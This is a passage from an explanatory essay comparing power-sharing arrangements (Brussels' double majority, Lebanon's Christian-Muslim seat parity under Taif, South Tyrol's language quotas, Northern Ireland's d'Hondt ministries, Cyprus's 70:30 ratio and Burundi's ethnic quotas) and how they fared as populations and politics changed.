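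Brussels also has a safeguard against giving one group only minor ministries. If the parties cannot agree on portfolios, the law divides them into five packages. The minister-president chooses first, the larger group takes the second and fourth choices, and the smaller group takes the third and fifth.

The system's strictest rules concern support in parliament. A list of ministers takes office without a further vote if a majority of the members in each language group signs it. Otherwise, the whole parliament elects the minister-president, and each group elects its own ministers. Lawmakers later added a second round in which support from a third of each group is enough, but parties still normally seek a majority in both groups. Michel's federal coalition would not have met that standard. Bringing down the whole government requires a majority of the parliament and of each group.

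After the election of 9 June 2024, the Brussels parties took 613 days to reach an agreement. They passed the previous Belgian record of 541 days in December 2025, The Brussels Times reported in *'Tumbling into the abyss'* (2025). The new government took the oath on 14 February 2026, with five French-speakers and three Dutch-speakers, including secretaries of state.

Brussels Signal's *Brussels agrees on government after 613 days of deadlock* (2026) reports that the coalition held 46 of the 72 French-speaking seats and nine of the 17 Dutch-speaking seats. The three French-speaking parties, the MR, the Socialists (PS) and Les Engagés, had one seat more than a majority of the whole parliament on their own. Under simple majority rule they could have governed without a single Dutch-speaker, which the double majority exists to prevent.

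The 17 Dutch-speaking seats were split among eight parties, and it took four of them to reach the minimum majority of nine: Groen (the greens), Vooruit, CD&V and the liberal party Anders. Any of the four could therefore end the majority by leaving, including CD&V, which had one seat in a parliament of 89. The language rule was meant to give Dutch-speakers a veto, but when their seats are this divided, it can give that veto to a single member.

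De Ruiter (2026) said the need for a majority in both groups complicated the talks, and The Brussels Times' *Metro 3, Good Move & balanced budget* (2026) said the same of the region's divided electoral system. Other accounts emphasize the parties. Belga News Agency's *Brussels coalition talks resume as seven parties seek breakthrough* traced the deadlock to Anders, the Flemish liberals, who long refused to join a government without the N-VA, while the PS refused to govern with it. The region's finances were also poor, and the final negotiations focused on balancing the budget by 2029. An opinion piece, The Brussels Times' *The Brussels dice have been cast, but questions remain*, credited the breakthrough, which came without any change to the language rules, to reported back-channel talks between the MR, the PS and Anders.

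Reuchamps found in 2008 that politicians from both language groups described a habit of compromise. Early fears that ministers who answered mainly to their own group would take hard positions and paralyze the region had not come true. Brussels also formed its government within two months of the 2019 election under essentially the same rules, so the rules alone cannot explain a delay of twenty months. Long delays can also happen without a double-majority requirement, as when the federal government took a record 541 days to form. But the rules did make this particular quarrel harder to escape. With a simple majority, the other parties could have left Anders and the N-VA to their dispute and governed without them.

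### Parity, federalism and party bargaining

Belgium's language conflict has been bitter but almost entirely peaceful. It is difficult to credit the 1970 rule requiring an equal cabinet for that peace, because party leaders were already forming cabinets that were equal or nearly so. During the debate, one senator dismissed the new article as a lure that merely recognized an established fact. The article did turn a habit into a guarantee, which has some value to a minority whose share of the population may shrink.

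Federalism probably did more than cabinet parity to reduce tension between the language groups. The 1970 reform began to move cultural policy away from the central government, and later reforms moved most of education and large parts of economic policy to the communities and regions. French speakers no longer need an equal cabinet to keep a Flemish majority from deciding what their schools teach, because the federal cabinet no longer runs those schools. Since the same reform introduced both parity and autonomy, nobody can observe how Belgium would have fared with only one of them.

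De Briey (2005), in *Centripetalism in Consociational Democracy*, argues that power-sharing kept Belgium peaceful without reducing the pressure to pull apart. The main parties split along language lines between 1968 and 1978, so a Flemish politician now gains no votes by pleasing voters in Wallonia, the French-speaking south. Deschouwer and Van Parijs, in *Une circonscription fédérale pour tous les Belges*, similarly argue that candidates have reason to outbid one another within their own community and that the federal government loses legitimacy. Leaders who won votes by promising not to compromise must then do so in an equally divided cabinet.

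De Briey's remedy leaves the groups' seats in place and changes who fills them. Every voter would cast one ballot for representatives of their own group and another for representatives of the other group, with the home ballots weighing more:

party's result = C × (its share of ballots in its own group) + (1 − C) × (its share of ballots in the other group)

C, the weight given to home ballots, lies between 0.5 and 1. At 1 only home ballots count, as in Belgium now. Suppose C is 0.8. A party with 30 per cent at home and nothing across the border gets 24 per cent. A more conciliatory party with 25 per cent at home and 30 per cent across the border gets 26 per cent, and beats it. The proposal would change what ministers have to do to win office, which parity does not.

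The effect most safely attributed to parity is a narrower one, on how many ministries each coalition party receives. Coalition parties usually divide ministries roughly in line with the seats they bring. In the Michel government of 2014, the MR brought 20 of the coalition's 85 seats, which would have earned it about three of the fourteen posts. It received seven, because Article 99 required seven French-speakers and no other French-speaking party had joined. Parity gives French-speakers one more post than their share of the population would, but in 2014 it gave the MR about four more than its share of coalition seats would have.

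## What happened to Lebanon's fixed seats as its population changed?

Under Belgium's rule, the larger language group loses about one cabinet post. Lebanon's law reserves each of the 128 seats in parliament for a particular sect, such as the Shia or the Maronites, who belong to the country's largest Christian church. Lebanon's population has also changed far more than Belgium's.

*The Unraveling of Lebanon's Taif Agreement* (Bahout, 2016) traces Lebanon's practice of allocating seats by sect to the settlement of a civil war in 1860. The Ottoman Empire then gave Mount Lebanon a council with seats for its six main sects in proportion to their numbers. In 1920 France created Greater Lebanon by joining Mount Lebanon to neighboring areas where many more Muslims lived.

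### The 1932 census and the six-to-five ratio

Twelve years later, Lebanon held what is still its most recent census, which counted people by sect. Christians made up just over half of the residents. The census also counted emigrants, most of whom were Christian, which widened the Christian lead.

At independence in 1943, President Bechara el-Khoury, a Maronite, and Prime Minister Riad al-Solh, a Sunni, divided power through an unwritten agreement called the National Pact. Christians would stop looking to France for protection, and Muslims would give up on joining a larger Arab state. According to Bahout, the pact also implied that Maronites would hold the presidency, Sunnis the premiership and Shia the post of speaker. Christians would have six seats for every five held by Muslims, with the Druze counted as Muslims. The same ratio applied to the cabinet and the civil service.

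The last parliament elected before the civil war had 54 Christians and 45 Muslims. If Christians were 51 per cent of the population, proportional allocation would have given them 50 or 51 of those 99 seats, so the ratio was at first only three or four seats away from proportion. The gap then grew because Muslims had larger families and Christians were for a long time more likely to emigrate. *Country overview*, from the European Union's asylum agency (EUAA), puts Christians at about 32 per cent of the population, and other estimates are as low as 28 per cent. The year in which Christians stopped being the majority is unknown because there was no census.

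### How far did the ratio cause the civil war?

Muslim politicians began to contest the division of power in the 1960s. According to Bahout, they first wanted a better balance between the two religions, but by the time civil war broke out they were demanding one person, one vote. The war lasted from 1975 to 1990 and killed more than 100,000 people.

The ratio was a real grievance but is a weak explanation for the war. Bahout says that sectarianism dominated the domestic side of the conflict, but he traces the war largely to regional causes: the Arab-Israeli conflict, the rise of armed Palestinian groups, rivalries between Arab states and the Cold War. The Palestine Liberation Organization had moved its base to Lebanon after Jordan expelled it, and the Lebanese disagreed bitterly about whether it should be free to fight Israel from their territory, a dispute that no division of seats would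 have settled. Bahout also says Lebanon lacked economic growth that reached all its communities, which he regards as a condition for lasting power-sharing.

The timing also suggests that the seat ratio was not the main cause of the war. Bahout notes that the parties had more or less agreed on new sectarian shares early in the war. In February 1976, President Suleiman Frangieh announced a reform program that included equal seats for Christians and Muslims, but the war went on for another fourteen years.

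The ratio may still have contributed indirectly. For three decades, Muslims had no agreed procedure for changing it, which probably strengthened those who said that arguing was useless. The ratio also came with a presidency reserved for a Maronite. An equal split of the 99 seats would have given Muslims only four or five more than the 45 they had, whereas the president had wide powers over the whole government.

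### Equal seats after Taif

The parliament elected in 1972 stayed in office throughout the war. In 1989 its surviving members met in Taif, Saudi Arabia, and negotiated the agreement that ended the fighting. The agreement transferred executive power from the president to the cabinet as a whole and gave Christians and Muslims equal numbers in parliament, the cabinet and the highest civil service posts, regardless of how the population later changed.

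Christians did not have to give up any seats in parliament. *Electoral/Political Party Reform*, part of the Peace Accords Matrix database on how peace agreements are carried out, records that parliament reached parity in 1990 by adding nine Muslim seats, for a planned total of 108, with 54 for each side. In 1992, before any election for those 108 seats, the government raised the total to 128. It had first proposed 134, partly to make 128 easier for opponents to accept, according to a political scientist cited in the database.

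| Sect | Seats before the war | Seats now |
|---|---|---|
| Maronite | 30 | 34 |
| Greek Orthodox | 11 | 14 |
| Greek Catholic | 6 | 8 |
| Armenian Orthodox | 4 | 5 |
| Armenian Catholic | 1 | 1 |
| Protestant | 1 | 1 |
| Other Christian minorities | 1 | 1 |
| **All Christians** | **54** | **64** |
| Sunni | 20 | 27 |
| Shia | 19 | 27 |
| Druze | 6 | 8 |
| Alawite | 0 | 2 |
| **All Muslims** | **45** | **64** |

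The present rule combines equal and proportional representation. It is set out in Article 24 of the Constitution and applies until parliament passes an election law without sectarian seats. *Lebanon*, a guide from the US-based National Democratic Institute, summarizes its three parts: equal representation of Christians and Muslims, proportional representation of the sects within each religion, and proportional representation of the regions. Under Article 95, the arrangement is transitional and parliament must work towards abolishing political sectarianism.

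The second part calls for proportional seats, which would require a headcount, but the law fixes the number for each sect instead. The EU asylum agency estimates that Sunnis and Shia are each about 30 per cent of the population, Druze 5 per cent and Alawites less than 1 per cent. Dividing the 64 Muslim seats in those proportions would give 29 each to Sunnis and Shia, five to the Druze and one to the Alawites. The Druze actually have eight and the Alawites two, so the fixed numbers favor the smaller Muslim sects.

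### Who elects the holders of reserved seats?

Each seat is reserved for a member of a particular sect, but voters of any sect can help elect that member. Under the 2017 election law, each voter chooses a list of candidates in one of fifteen districts and may also give a preferential vote to one person on that list, of any sect. The lists that pass a threshold share the district's seats in proportion to their votes. Officials then assign seats to candidates in order of their preferential votes, skipping anyone whose sect or list has already received all its seats.

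In the West Bekaa–Rachaya district, for example, Sunnis were nearly half of the voters at the time of the 2018 election, and Muslims of all sects, including Druze, were about 78 per cent. The district has two Christian seats, one Maronite and one Greek Orthodox, and its Muslim voters can decide who fills both. Greek Catholics have no seat there, although they were slightly more numerous than either the Maronites or the Greek Orthodox. In the mostly Maronite district of Byblos–Kesrwan, Shia were only about a tenth of the voters, so Christians have a large say in who takes the one Shia seat.

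Alliances between parties can greatly widen the gap between seats and voters. The Free Patriotic Movement, a mainly Christian party, won the Protestant seat in western Beirut in 2018 with 1.33 per cent of the district's vote. Its candidate was on a list with the Shia parties Hezbollah and Amal, whose supporters cast many more of the votes that earned the list its seats.

Like De Briey's proposal for Belgium, Lebanon's system gives candidates a reason to seek votes outside their own group, but it does not give extra weight to votes from within the group. A Christian elected by Muslim voters may therefore help connect the two communities or merely depend on a Muslim party leader. Many Christian politicians have complained about such dependence. The "Orthodox law", a plan that parliamentary committees approved in 2013 but that was never enacted, would have had each sect elect only its own members.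 This would have given Christian voters control of the Christian seats, but it would also have removed candidates' reason to seek votes outside their sect.

### How much more does a Christian vote count?

When the two religions have equal seats, the ratio of seats per voter depends only on their shares of the electorate:

seats per Christian voter ÷ seats per Muslim voter = Muslim share of voters ÷ Christian share of voters

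If Christians are 35 per cent of registered voters, an equal split of seats gives them about 1.86 times as many seats per voter as non-Christians (65 ÷ 35). Under the old six-to-five ratio, this figure would be a fifth higher.

| Christian share | Ratio with equal seats | Ratio with six-to-five seats |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.96 | 1.15 |
| 45% | 1.22 | 1.47 |
| 40% | 1.50 | 1.80 |
| 35% | 1.86 | 2.23 |
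| 30% | 2.33 | 2.80 |

Parity in 1990 therefore reduced Christian overrepresentation without ending it, and the overrepresentation grows again whenever the Christian share falls.

The electoral rolls are not a reliable measure of that share. L'Orient Today's *Mapping Lebanon I*, which broke down 3.97 million voter records from 2022 by district and sect, explains that emigrants stay on the rolls, as do dead people whose families have not reported the death. Some children of Lebanese fathers never get onto the rolls because nobody registered their birth. If Christians are a larger share of emigrants than of residents, they will also be a larger share of registered voters than of residents.

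The ratio also describes sects' shares of seats rather than individual voters' power, since people of all sects in a district vote for the same seats. How much a person's vote counts depends on where that person is registered, usually the father's district or, for a married woman, the husband's. The Interior Ministry's preliminary rolls for February 2026 list about 4.29 million voters, including 144,000 registered abroad. Byblos–Kesrwan has about 24,300 of these voters for each seat, while the southern district around Nabatieh and Bint Jbeil, where eight of the eleven seats are Shia, has about 49,700. A vote in Byblos–Kesrwan therefore carries about twice the weight of a vote in the southern district. This difference affects voters of every sect, so a Shia voter in Byblos has the same advantage as a Maronite neighbor.

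### Guarantee or cause of paralysis?

Defenders of parity see it as a concession needed for peace. At Taif, Christian leaders accepted a much weaker presidency in return for half the seats, regardless of their share of the population, so that no one could use a falling birth rate to reopen the bargain. This is the promise version of the founding-partners argument. It requires a real agreement that many living people remember, which Lebanon has. Bahout writes that the system, despite its faults, has helped keep the country at peace, and that many Lebanese seem to consider it the least bad option when they look at their neighbors.

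Two facts weaken the claim that equal seats kept Christians in the settlement. In 1992 many Christians boycotted the first election under the new formula because the government held it before Syrian troops had left. Candidates still filled the Christian seats, so Christians held half of parliament even though much of the Christian electorate had not voted. Syria also controlled Lebanese politics until 2005, and Bahout calls it the system's ultimate regulator. Nobody knows whether parity would have kept the peace in those years without Syrian control.

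Critics blame the sectarian division of power for paralysis. When Bahout wrote in 2016, Lebanon had no president and its parliament had been paralyzed since 2013. But the mechanisms he describes are mostly vetoes. Important cabinet decisions need a two-thirds majority, so a bloc with just over a third of the ministers can stop them. Shia ministers have repeatedly been able to do this because they are better organized than the others. The prime minister also has to draw up the cabinet's agenda with the speaker. Neither rule depends on Christians and Muslims having equal numbers.

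Christian and Muslim deputies do not vote as two opposing blocs, which would paralyze a parliament split equally between them. Since 2005 the main rival alliances have each included Christian and Muslim parties. Bahout argues that political life since Taif has revolved around three groups, Christians, Sunnis and Shia, and that the sharpest rivalry has been between the two Muslim sects. Equal seats for Christians and Muslims do not address that rivalry. Giving each of the three groups a third of the seats, as is sometimes proposed, would match the three-way contest better, but it would cut the Christian share from 64 seats to about 43 and leave no obvious place for the Druze.

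The complaint that the system entrenches sectarianism is more convincing. Candidates have to run as members of a sect, and Bahout thinks the model's main flaw is that it gives sectarian identities political and legal status at the expense of a common identity. Leaders also distribute public posts and money as their community's share, which he says fairly quickly made corruption an accepted form of political behavior. But giving each sect seats in proportion to its population would have the same effects, so this is an argument against reserving seats by religion at all, however they are divided.

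### Taif's promise and the postponed election

The Taif Agreement promised to end sectarian seats in parliament. It called for a national committee to discuss how to abolish political sectarianism. Once parliament no longer had sectarian seats, a new senate would represent the religious communities and have a say on vital national matters. Bahout suspects that few of those involved expected this to happen. More than thirty-five years later, Lebanon has no senate, and every seat in parliament still belongs to a sect.

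Politicians now use the promise to end sectarian seats as a bargaining position. According to EUAA's *Political and economic developments*, at a September 2025 parliamentary session on the election law, members from Hezbollah and Amal suggested linking Hezbollah's disarmament to full implementation of the Taif Agreement. The agreement had called for all militias to disband and for sectarian seats to end, so each side could accuse the other of ignoring part of it. Christian leaders called for decentralization or federalism, which would give their communities more control over their own areas and make the division of seats in parliament matter less.

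Parliamentary elections were due in May 2026. On 9 March, a week after Hezbollah entered the war between Iran and the United States and Israel, members voted by 76 to 41, with four abstentions, to extend their term by two years. According to *An Extension Under Fire* (Kayssi, 2026), the dispute was about the length of the delay, since nobody at the session thought a May election was realistic. The major Christian parties wanted a shorter postponement, but Speaker Nabih Berri, who leads Amal, put only the two-year proposal to a vote. Muslims have 64 seats, so at least 12 of the 76 votes in favor came from Christians, which is further evidence that the two halves do not vote as blocs.

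The division of the top offices also affected the debate. Kayssi explains that if parliament's term had run out and the government had then fallen, the Shia speaker's office would have been vacant and the Sunni prime minister would have been only a caretaker, leaving the Maronite president as the only leader with full powers during a war. The Constitutional Council unanimously upheld the extension on 7 April but added that parliament should shorten it if conditions allowed, according to International IDEA's *Parliamentary elections postponed by two years until 2028* (2026).

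Members of parliament are again debating the election law. Libnanews' *Législatives* (2026) counted ten proposals in October, on matters such as districts and the votes of Lebanese abroad. The long-promised senate is also under discussion, according to *الانتخابات... تمديد جديد في الأفق؟* on Tayyar, the Free Patriotic Movement's news site. The article quotes unnamed political sources who expect a dispute over the law to become the excuse for postponing the election again. Libnanews' *Prolonger le Parlement jusqu’en 2030 ?* (2026) found talk of extending parliament's term to 2030 but no decision or agreement. At the start of December the government approved an amendment to the law and left parliament to decide on a quota for women, Khalifa (2026) reports in *موافقة حكومية على تعديل قانون الانتخابات*.

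Two of the disputes concern who would elect the reserved seats. Berri has proposed making the whole country a single district. Christians would keep their 64 seats, but Christian parties object because a mostly Muslim electorate would help choose who fills each one. The other dispute concerns voters abroad, who under the 2017 law would elect six extra members, one each for Maronites, Greek Orthodox, Greek Catholics, Sunnis, Shia and Druze. International IDEA (2025) notes that this constituency has never been created and that people abroad have voted in their home districts instead. The six seats would extend parity from the two religions to individual sects, giving the Druze as many as the Shia, who are about six times as numerous in Lebanon.

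### The problem of revising a fixed ratio

The group that a fixed ratio favors is usually well placed to block changes to it. Before the war, Christians held 54 of the 99 seats in Lebanon's parliament, so it could not revise the ratio or order a census without some Christian votes.

Delay also increased the number of seats Christians stood to lose in a revision. In the 1940s, a strictly proportional division of 99 seats would have taken three or four from them. Once they were down to 40 per cent of the population, they would have lost 14. A group whose share keeps shrinking has more reason each year to resist both a new ratio and the census that would justify it. Belgium also has no current count of its larger language groups, but parity in its cabinet is not meant to reflect their numbers.

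The group that expects to gain from the count also has an interest in how it is done. The rules must settle whether to include emigrants, as the 1932 census did, and how to treat residents without papers. L'Orient Today cites a 2021 study which estimated that half of the stateless people in the northern region of Akkar had Lebanese fathers who never registered them. Adding them to the population or leaving out emigrants would change the sects' shares even without any new births or migration.

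Taif dealt with this problem by dividing seats equally between Christians and Muslims regardless of population. A census can no longer directly reduce the number of Christian seats, though it would show how far parity departs from proportion. It could still lead to fewer seats for the Druze and the Alawites, whose shares are supposed to be proportional within the Muslim half, and it would show whether Sunnis or Shia are more numerous. Several groups therefore have reasons to avoid a census, which may help explain why guaranteed parity has not led to a new one.

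Enlarging parliament makes it easier to revise each sect's share of seats, as it did between 1990 and 1992, because no sect has to give up a seat. But this becomes impractical when the change is large. To reduce the Christian share to 35 per cent without abolishing any of the 64 Christian seats, Lebanon would need a parliament of 183 members.

The founders could also have written a schedule for revision into the original agreement, like the one for Belgium's Chamber. Christians still had a majority in 1943, and a recount every twenty years might have looked harmless to them. More probably they would have refused, since they wanted a guarantee because they feared becoming a minority. If seats had followed population but no religion could fall below, say, 40 per cent, Christians would have had part of that guarantee and Muslims part of the adjustment.

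Taif set no deadline for ending sectarian seats, so parity continues until parliament acts, and that default matters as much as the formula. Under Article 24, parliament could end parity by passing an election law without sectarian seats. Keeping those seats but dividing them differently between Christians and Muslims would require a constitutional amendment, which takes two-thirds of the members. Any 43 of the 128 members can therefore block a new ratio, but they cannot by themselves block the abolition of sectarian seats. If parity had been set to expire on a fixed date unless parliament renewed it, its opponents could have ended it by blocking the renewal, and Christian leaders would have had much less reason to sign the agreement in 1989.

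## What happened where seats followed population or a ratio in between?

South Tyrol, a mostly German-speaking province in northern Italy, counts its language groups about every ten years and adjusts their shares of public jobs to the result. Lebanon's leaders have avoided such a count of their country's groups since 1932.

### South Tyrol's declared languages

Italy took South Tyrol from Austria after the First World War. The fascist government settled Italian-speakers there and kept German-speakers out of most public jobs. Italy promised Austria a fairer division of these jobs in 1946, but little changed until after a bombing campaign that began in the 1950s. The autonomy statute of 1972 gave the language groups public posts in proportion to their size, with exceptions including the police. The rule affects much of the workforce. *Aktuelles und Publikationen*, from the provincial statistics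 institute ASTAT, lists 44,039 employees in local administrations and 5,842 in state ones, in a province of just over half a million people.

In the latest count, according to ASTAT's *Informationskampagne Campagna informativa*, Italian citizens who lived in the province on 30 September 2023 were asked to choose Italian, German or Ladin, a Romance language of the Dolomite valleys. They answered anonymously and could do so online. The encyclopedia article *South Tyrol* gives the 2024 results as shares of the whole population: 57.6 per cent German, 22.6 per cent Italian, 3.7 per cent Ladin and 16.1 per cent other languages, mainly spoken by recent immigrants. Excluding speakers of other languages, about 69 per cent are German-speakers, 27 per cent Italian-speakers and 4 per cent Ladins. Each of these three shares had changed by less than one percentage point since 2011.

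The anonymous count sets the size of each group's quota. Anyone who wants a post under the quota must also make a personal declaration of which group they belong to, which a court keeps in a sealed envelope until the person needs it. People who feel they belong to none of the three groups can say so, but must still attach themselves to one. Nobody tests whether a declaration is true, so a bilingual applicant could pick the group with more vacancies. To discourage this, the law makes people wait five years before changing a declaration and another two before the change takes effect.

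Before a reform in 2005, people declared their own language group as part of the official count, and refusing had consequences. Alexander Langer, a Green politician who opposed dividing people by language, could not run for mayor of Bolzano in 1995 because he had not declared a group. Eurac Research's *Autonomy Report* (2025) acknowledges that daily life in the province is more diverse than the three legal groups. In Italy's national school survey, fewer than 60 per cent of South Tyrol's pupils give German as their main language at home, and more than 10 per cent give a language outside the three. Some of the difference from the official count is due to the survey including pupils without Italian citizenship, but many children also grow up speaking both German and Italian.

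The provincial executive must instead reflect the language groups' strength in the provincial council, which voters elect without a quota for Italian-speakers. In 2023 Italian-speakers won only five of the 35 council seats, or 14 per cent, about half their share of the count. Their exact share of the new executive's eleven posts was 1.57, which was rounded up to two. With nine posts, it would have been 1.29, rounded down to one.

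The bombings ended in the late 1980s, and Austria formally declared its dispute with Italy settled in 1992. The job quotas probably helped, since they corrected the visible exclusion of German-speakers from public jobs, such as those in post offices. But the same statute gave the province its own powers over schools and much else, and later reforms let it keep most of the taxes raised there. Sharing jobs by quota is also easier when people who miss out can find good work elsewhere, and South Tyrol is Italy's wealthiest province. In 2024, 6.6 per cent of its people were at risk of poverty or social exclusion, against an EU average of 21.4 per cent.

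### Northern Ireland's turns at choosing ministries

Northern Ireland divides most of its ministries among parties, without counting Catholics and Protestants. In the 2021 census, 46 per cent of people had a Catholic background and 43 per cent a Protestant or other Christian one. Most nationalist voters are Catholic and most unionist voters are Protestant, so dividing ministries by party roughly divides them by community too. Parties that identify as neither nationalist nor unionist can also win ministries.

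The parties take turns to choose, in an order set by the d'Hondt method. Before each choice, every party has a priority number:

priority = seats in the Assembly ÷ (1 + ministries the party already holds)

The party with the highest number chooses any ministry still available. The table shows the February 2024 rounds, based on the seats won in 2022 by Sinn Féin (nationalist), the Democratic Unionist Party (DUP), Alliance (neither), the Ulster Unionist Party (UUP) and the Social Democratic and Labour Party (SDLP, nationalist).

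| Round | Sinn Féin (27 seats) | DUP (25) | Alliance (17) | UUP (9) | SDLP (8) | Chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 | 25 | 8.5 | 9 | 8 | Sinn Féin |
| 2 | 13.5 | 25 | 8.5 | 9 | 8 | DUP |
| 3 | 13.5 | 12.5 | 8.5 | 9 | 8 | Sinn Féin |
| 4 | 9 | 12.5 | 8.5 | 9 | 8 | DUP |
| 5 | 9 | 8.3 | 8.5 | 9 | 8 | Sinn Féin |
| 6 | 6.75 | 8.3 | 8.5 | 9 | 8 | UUP |
| 7 | 6.75 | 8.3 | 8.5 | 4.5 | 8 | Alliance |

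Sinn Féin won the tie in round five because it had more first-preference votes. Alliance starts at 8.5 because it already held the justice ministry. The Assembly fills that post first, by a vote that needs support from both unionists and nationalists, since neither side trusted the other with policing and the courts. If justice had been part of the same rounds, Alliance would still have had two ministries, but it would have chosen third as well as last.

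The SDLP narrowly missed getting a ministry and went into opposition. Under the Sainte-Laguë method, which is less favourable to large parties, it would have had one of the eight ministries (counting justice), and Sinn Féin would have had two instead of three.

The top two posts are shared equally. In 2024 Sinn Féin, as the largest party, nominated Michelle O'Neill as First Minister, and the DUP, as the largest unionist party, nominated Emma Little-Pengelly as deputy First Minister. Despite the titles, they have equal powers and must act jointly, and if one resigns, the other loses office too. A larger lead in seats would give Sinn Féin more turns at choosing ministries but no more power in this joint office.

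D'Hondt spares parties the bargaining over ministries that helped to delay governments in Brussels, but they can still refuse to govern together. Northern Ireland had no working executive from 2002 to 2007, after allegations of republican spying, or from 2017 to 2020, after Sinn Féin's Martin McGuinness resigned over a costly heating subsidy. In February 2022 the DUP's First Minister resigned over post-Brexit trade rules, and the party refused to fill the joint office for two years. In 2017 and 2022 a single party could bring down the executive because both sides had to fill the top posts.

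The main paramilitary ceasefires in Northern Ireland began in 1994 and, after a breakdown, again in 1997, well before the executive first met in 1999. Large-scale violence also did not return during the long periods without an executive. Guaranteed ministries may have helped leaders on both sides accept the 1998 peace agreement, but the release of prisoners, police reform and pressure from the British, Irish and American governments also helped. Northern Ireland dominates recent research on consociational democracy, and Bogaards and colleagues describe that research as divided. They also cite a study with sobering conclusions about how Northern Ireland's parliamentary committees examine a government that has no opposition.

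### Cyprus and the 70:30 ratio

At independence from Britain in 1960, Greek Cypriots were about 77 per cent of the population of Cyprus and Turkish Cypriots about 18 per cent. The constitution gave Turkish Cypriots 15 of the 50 seats in the House of Representatives, three of the ten ministers, 30 per cent of civil service posts and 40 per cent of a planned army of 2,000. In proportion to their population, they would have had about nine House seats, two ministers and 360 soldiers instead of 800.

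Greek Cypriots objected that Turkish Cypriots had 30 per cent of the posts but were fewer than a fifth of the people. Turkish Cypriots saw themselves as one of two founding communities and regarded 30 per cent as already well below an equal share. The civil service caused the most trouble because the ratio there affected thousands of careers. Turkish Cypriot leaders wanted it applied quickly and in full, while Greek Cypriot leaders wanted to phase it in slowly, arguing that there were too few qualified Turkish Cypriot candidates.

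The seat ratio mattered less in the House because tax laws needed separate majorities among the Greek and Turkish Cypriot members. Eight of the 15 Turkish Cypriots could therefore block a tax that the other 42 members supported. With nine seats, their share by population, five could have done the same. The Turkish Cypriot members used this power to block tax legislation in 1961, partly to gain leverage over the civil service. That year the Turkish Cypriot vice-president, Fazil Küçük, also vetoed the government's plan for a mixed army. In 1963 a dispute over separate town councils for the two communities reached the constitutional court, which ruled against both sides. The court's neutral president, a German lawyer, resigned soon afterwards.

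On 30 November 1963 President Makarios, a Greek Cypriot, proposed thirteen amendments. They would have abolished the vetoes and separate majorities, and made the civil service and security forces proportional to population. They would have left the House at 35 to 15 and the cabinet at seven to three, so the division of seats was probably not his main complaint.

Turkey rejected the amendments, and fighting broke out in Nicosia on 21 December. Hundreds died over the following months, and Turkish Cypriots stopped taking part in the government. Greek Cypriots have generally described this as a withdrawal, while Turkish Cypriots say that violence and intimidation forced them out. United Nations peacekeepers arrived in March 1964. The island has been divided since 1974, when Turkey invaded after a coup backed by Greece's military government. The House now has 80 seats and still keeps 24 of them,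 or 30 per cent, empty for Turkish Cypriots.

A ratio closer to population might have caused fewer quarrels over jobs, but it would not have settled whether Cyprus should remain a single independent state. Many Greek Cypriots still wanted union with Greece, many Turkish Cypriots wanted partition, and both sides had armed groups. Britain, Greece and Turkey had negotiated the outlines of the settlement before the island's leaders accepted it, and all three had the right to act as guarantors. Greece and Turkey each favored one community, so their guarantees gave both communities a reason to seek help abroad before making concessions at home.

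### Burundi's quotas and its ruling party

Burundi favors its minority more strongly than Cyprus did. By the usual estimates, Hutu are 85 per cent of its people, Tutsi 14 per cent and Twa about 1 per cent. Tutsi officers had dominated the state for decades, and in 1993 a faction of the Tutsi-controlled army staged a coup that ended the country's move toward democracy and led to civil war. Raffoul and Ndayiragije, in *The review of constitutionalized ethnic quotas in Burundi*, sum up the peace agreement signed at Arusha, Tanzania, in 2000 as "security for the minority and democracy for the majority". Hutu parties wanted elections, and Tutsi parties wanted a guarantee that elections would not permanently shut them out of power.

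The 2005 constitution turned this bargain into quotas. Hutu have 60 per cent of the cabinet and Tutsi 40 per cent, and the same ratio applies in the National Assembly, the lower house, which also has three Twa members. Hutu and Tutsi have equal numbers in the Senate, which also has Twa members, and in the army and police. Equal numbers in the army gave Tutsi far more than 14 per cent of the posts but ended their control of the force.

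Burundi's present constitution, as translated in the Constitute Project's *Burundi 2018* (2018), allows at most 60 per cent of ministers to be Hutu and 40 per cent to be Tutsi. A cabinet can match both limits exactly only if its size is a multiple of five. A cabinet of thirteen, for example, can have at most seven Hutu and five Tutsi, which leaves one post that only a Twa could fill. The ministers responsible for the army and the police must also come from different ethnic groups.

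Voters choose the Assembly from party lists on which no more than two of any three consecutive candidates may share an ethnic group. Every party therefore needs Tutsi candidates, who can be elected without Tutsi votes. If the lists produced 67 Hutu and 33 Tutsi among 100 elected members, the electoral commission would have to appoint twelve more Tutsi to bring their share to 40 per cent.

That design had one clear success. Parties that had once recruited almost entirely from one ethnic group now presented mixed lists, and open ethnic appeals nearly vanished from campaigns. Raffoul and Ndayiragije find no ethnic voting in parliament even on land restitution, a very sensitive subject in Burundi. When a political crisis broke out in 2015, ethnic rhetoric reappeared but had little popular appeal. The quotas are one explanation. Another is that the two strongest parties, the ruling CNDD-FDD and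 the opposition CNL, both grew out of Hutu rebel movements, so the main contest for power no longer set Hutu against Tutsi.

The army may have benefited most. In *Burundi : Accord d'Arusha, une réussite qu'on cite plus qu'on ne relit* (2026), an opinion article in Iwacu, Blaise Nijimbere recalls that during the peace talks people commonly described any hopeless problem as "complicated as the army question". They did not believe that rebels could share barracks with the soldiers they had fought. Nijimbere regards their integration as a real if imperfect achievement that gave the country a minimum of trust. He also points out that the signing at Arusha did not itself end the war. The CNDD-FDD had not signed and kept fighting until it reached separate deals with the government.

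The quotas did much less to limit the CNDD-FDD, which won the 2005 election. The party met them by recruiting Tutsi, while Hutu wartime generals continued to dominate its internal decisions. It gave the most influential ministries to loyal Hutu and moved decisions into informal structures without quotas. It also interfered in UPRONA, once the main party of Tutsi politicians. In 2007 the Constitutional Court ruled that members of parliament lose their seats if their party expels them, so a Tutsi deputy who defended Tutsi interests against the party line risked losing their seat.

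The 2018 constitution kept the 60:40 and 50:50 ratios and extended ethnic quotas to the courts. But it also ended the guarantee of a national unity government, replaced the two vice-presidents with one whose duties were ceremonial, and gave many of their former powers to a prime minister who could come from any party or ethnic group. Ordinary laws now needed only a simple majority instead of two-thirds, so Tutsi members, with 40 per cent of the seats, could no longer block a law on their own by voting as a bloc.

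Ligue Iteka's *Trois ans au pouvoir* (2023), from a Burundian human rights group, suggests that the ratio is also weakening in practice. In its surveys of staff at the presidency, four of 12 people were Tutsi in 2021, four of 29 in 2022 and two of 26 in 2023, and all of them belonged to the ruling party. These small samples from a single office cannot show whether the cabinet or the army met its quota. The group's later *Report on the 5 Years of Ndayishimiye Governance* (2025) accuses the government more generally of failing to respect the quotas. But Foreign Minister Edouard Bizimana told a United Nations review that the 2018 constitution ensured all citizens' participation, according to the Burundi Times' *UN reviews Burundi’s Ethnic Quota System amid progress reports*.

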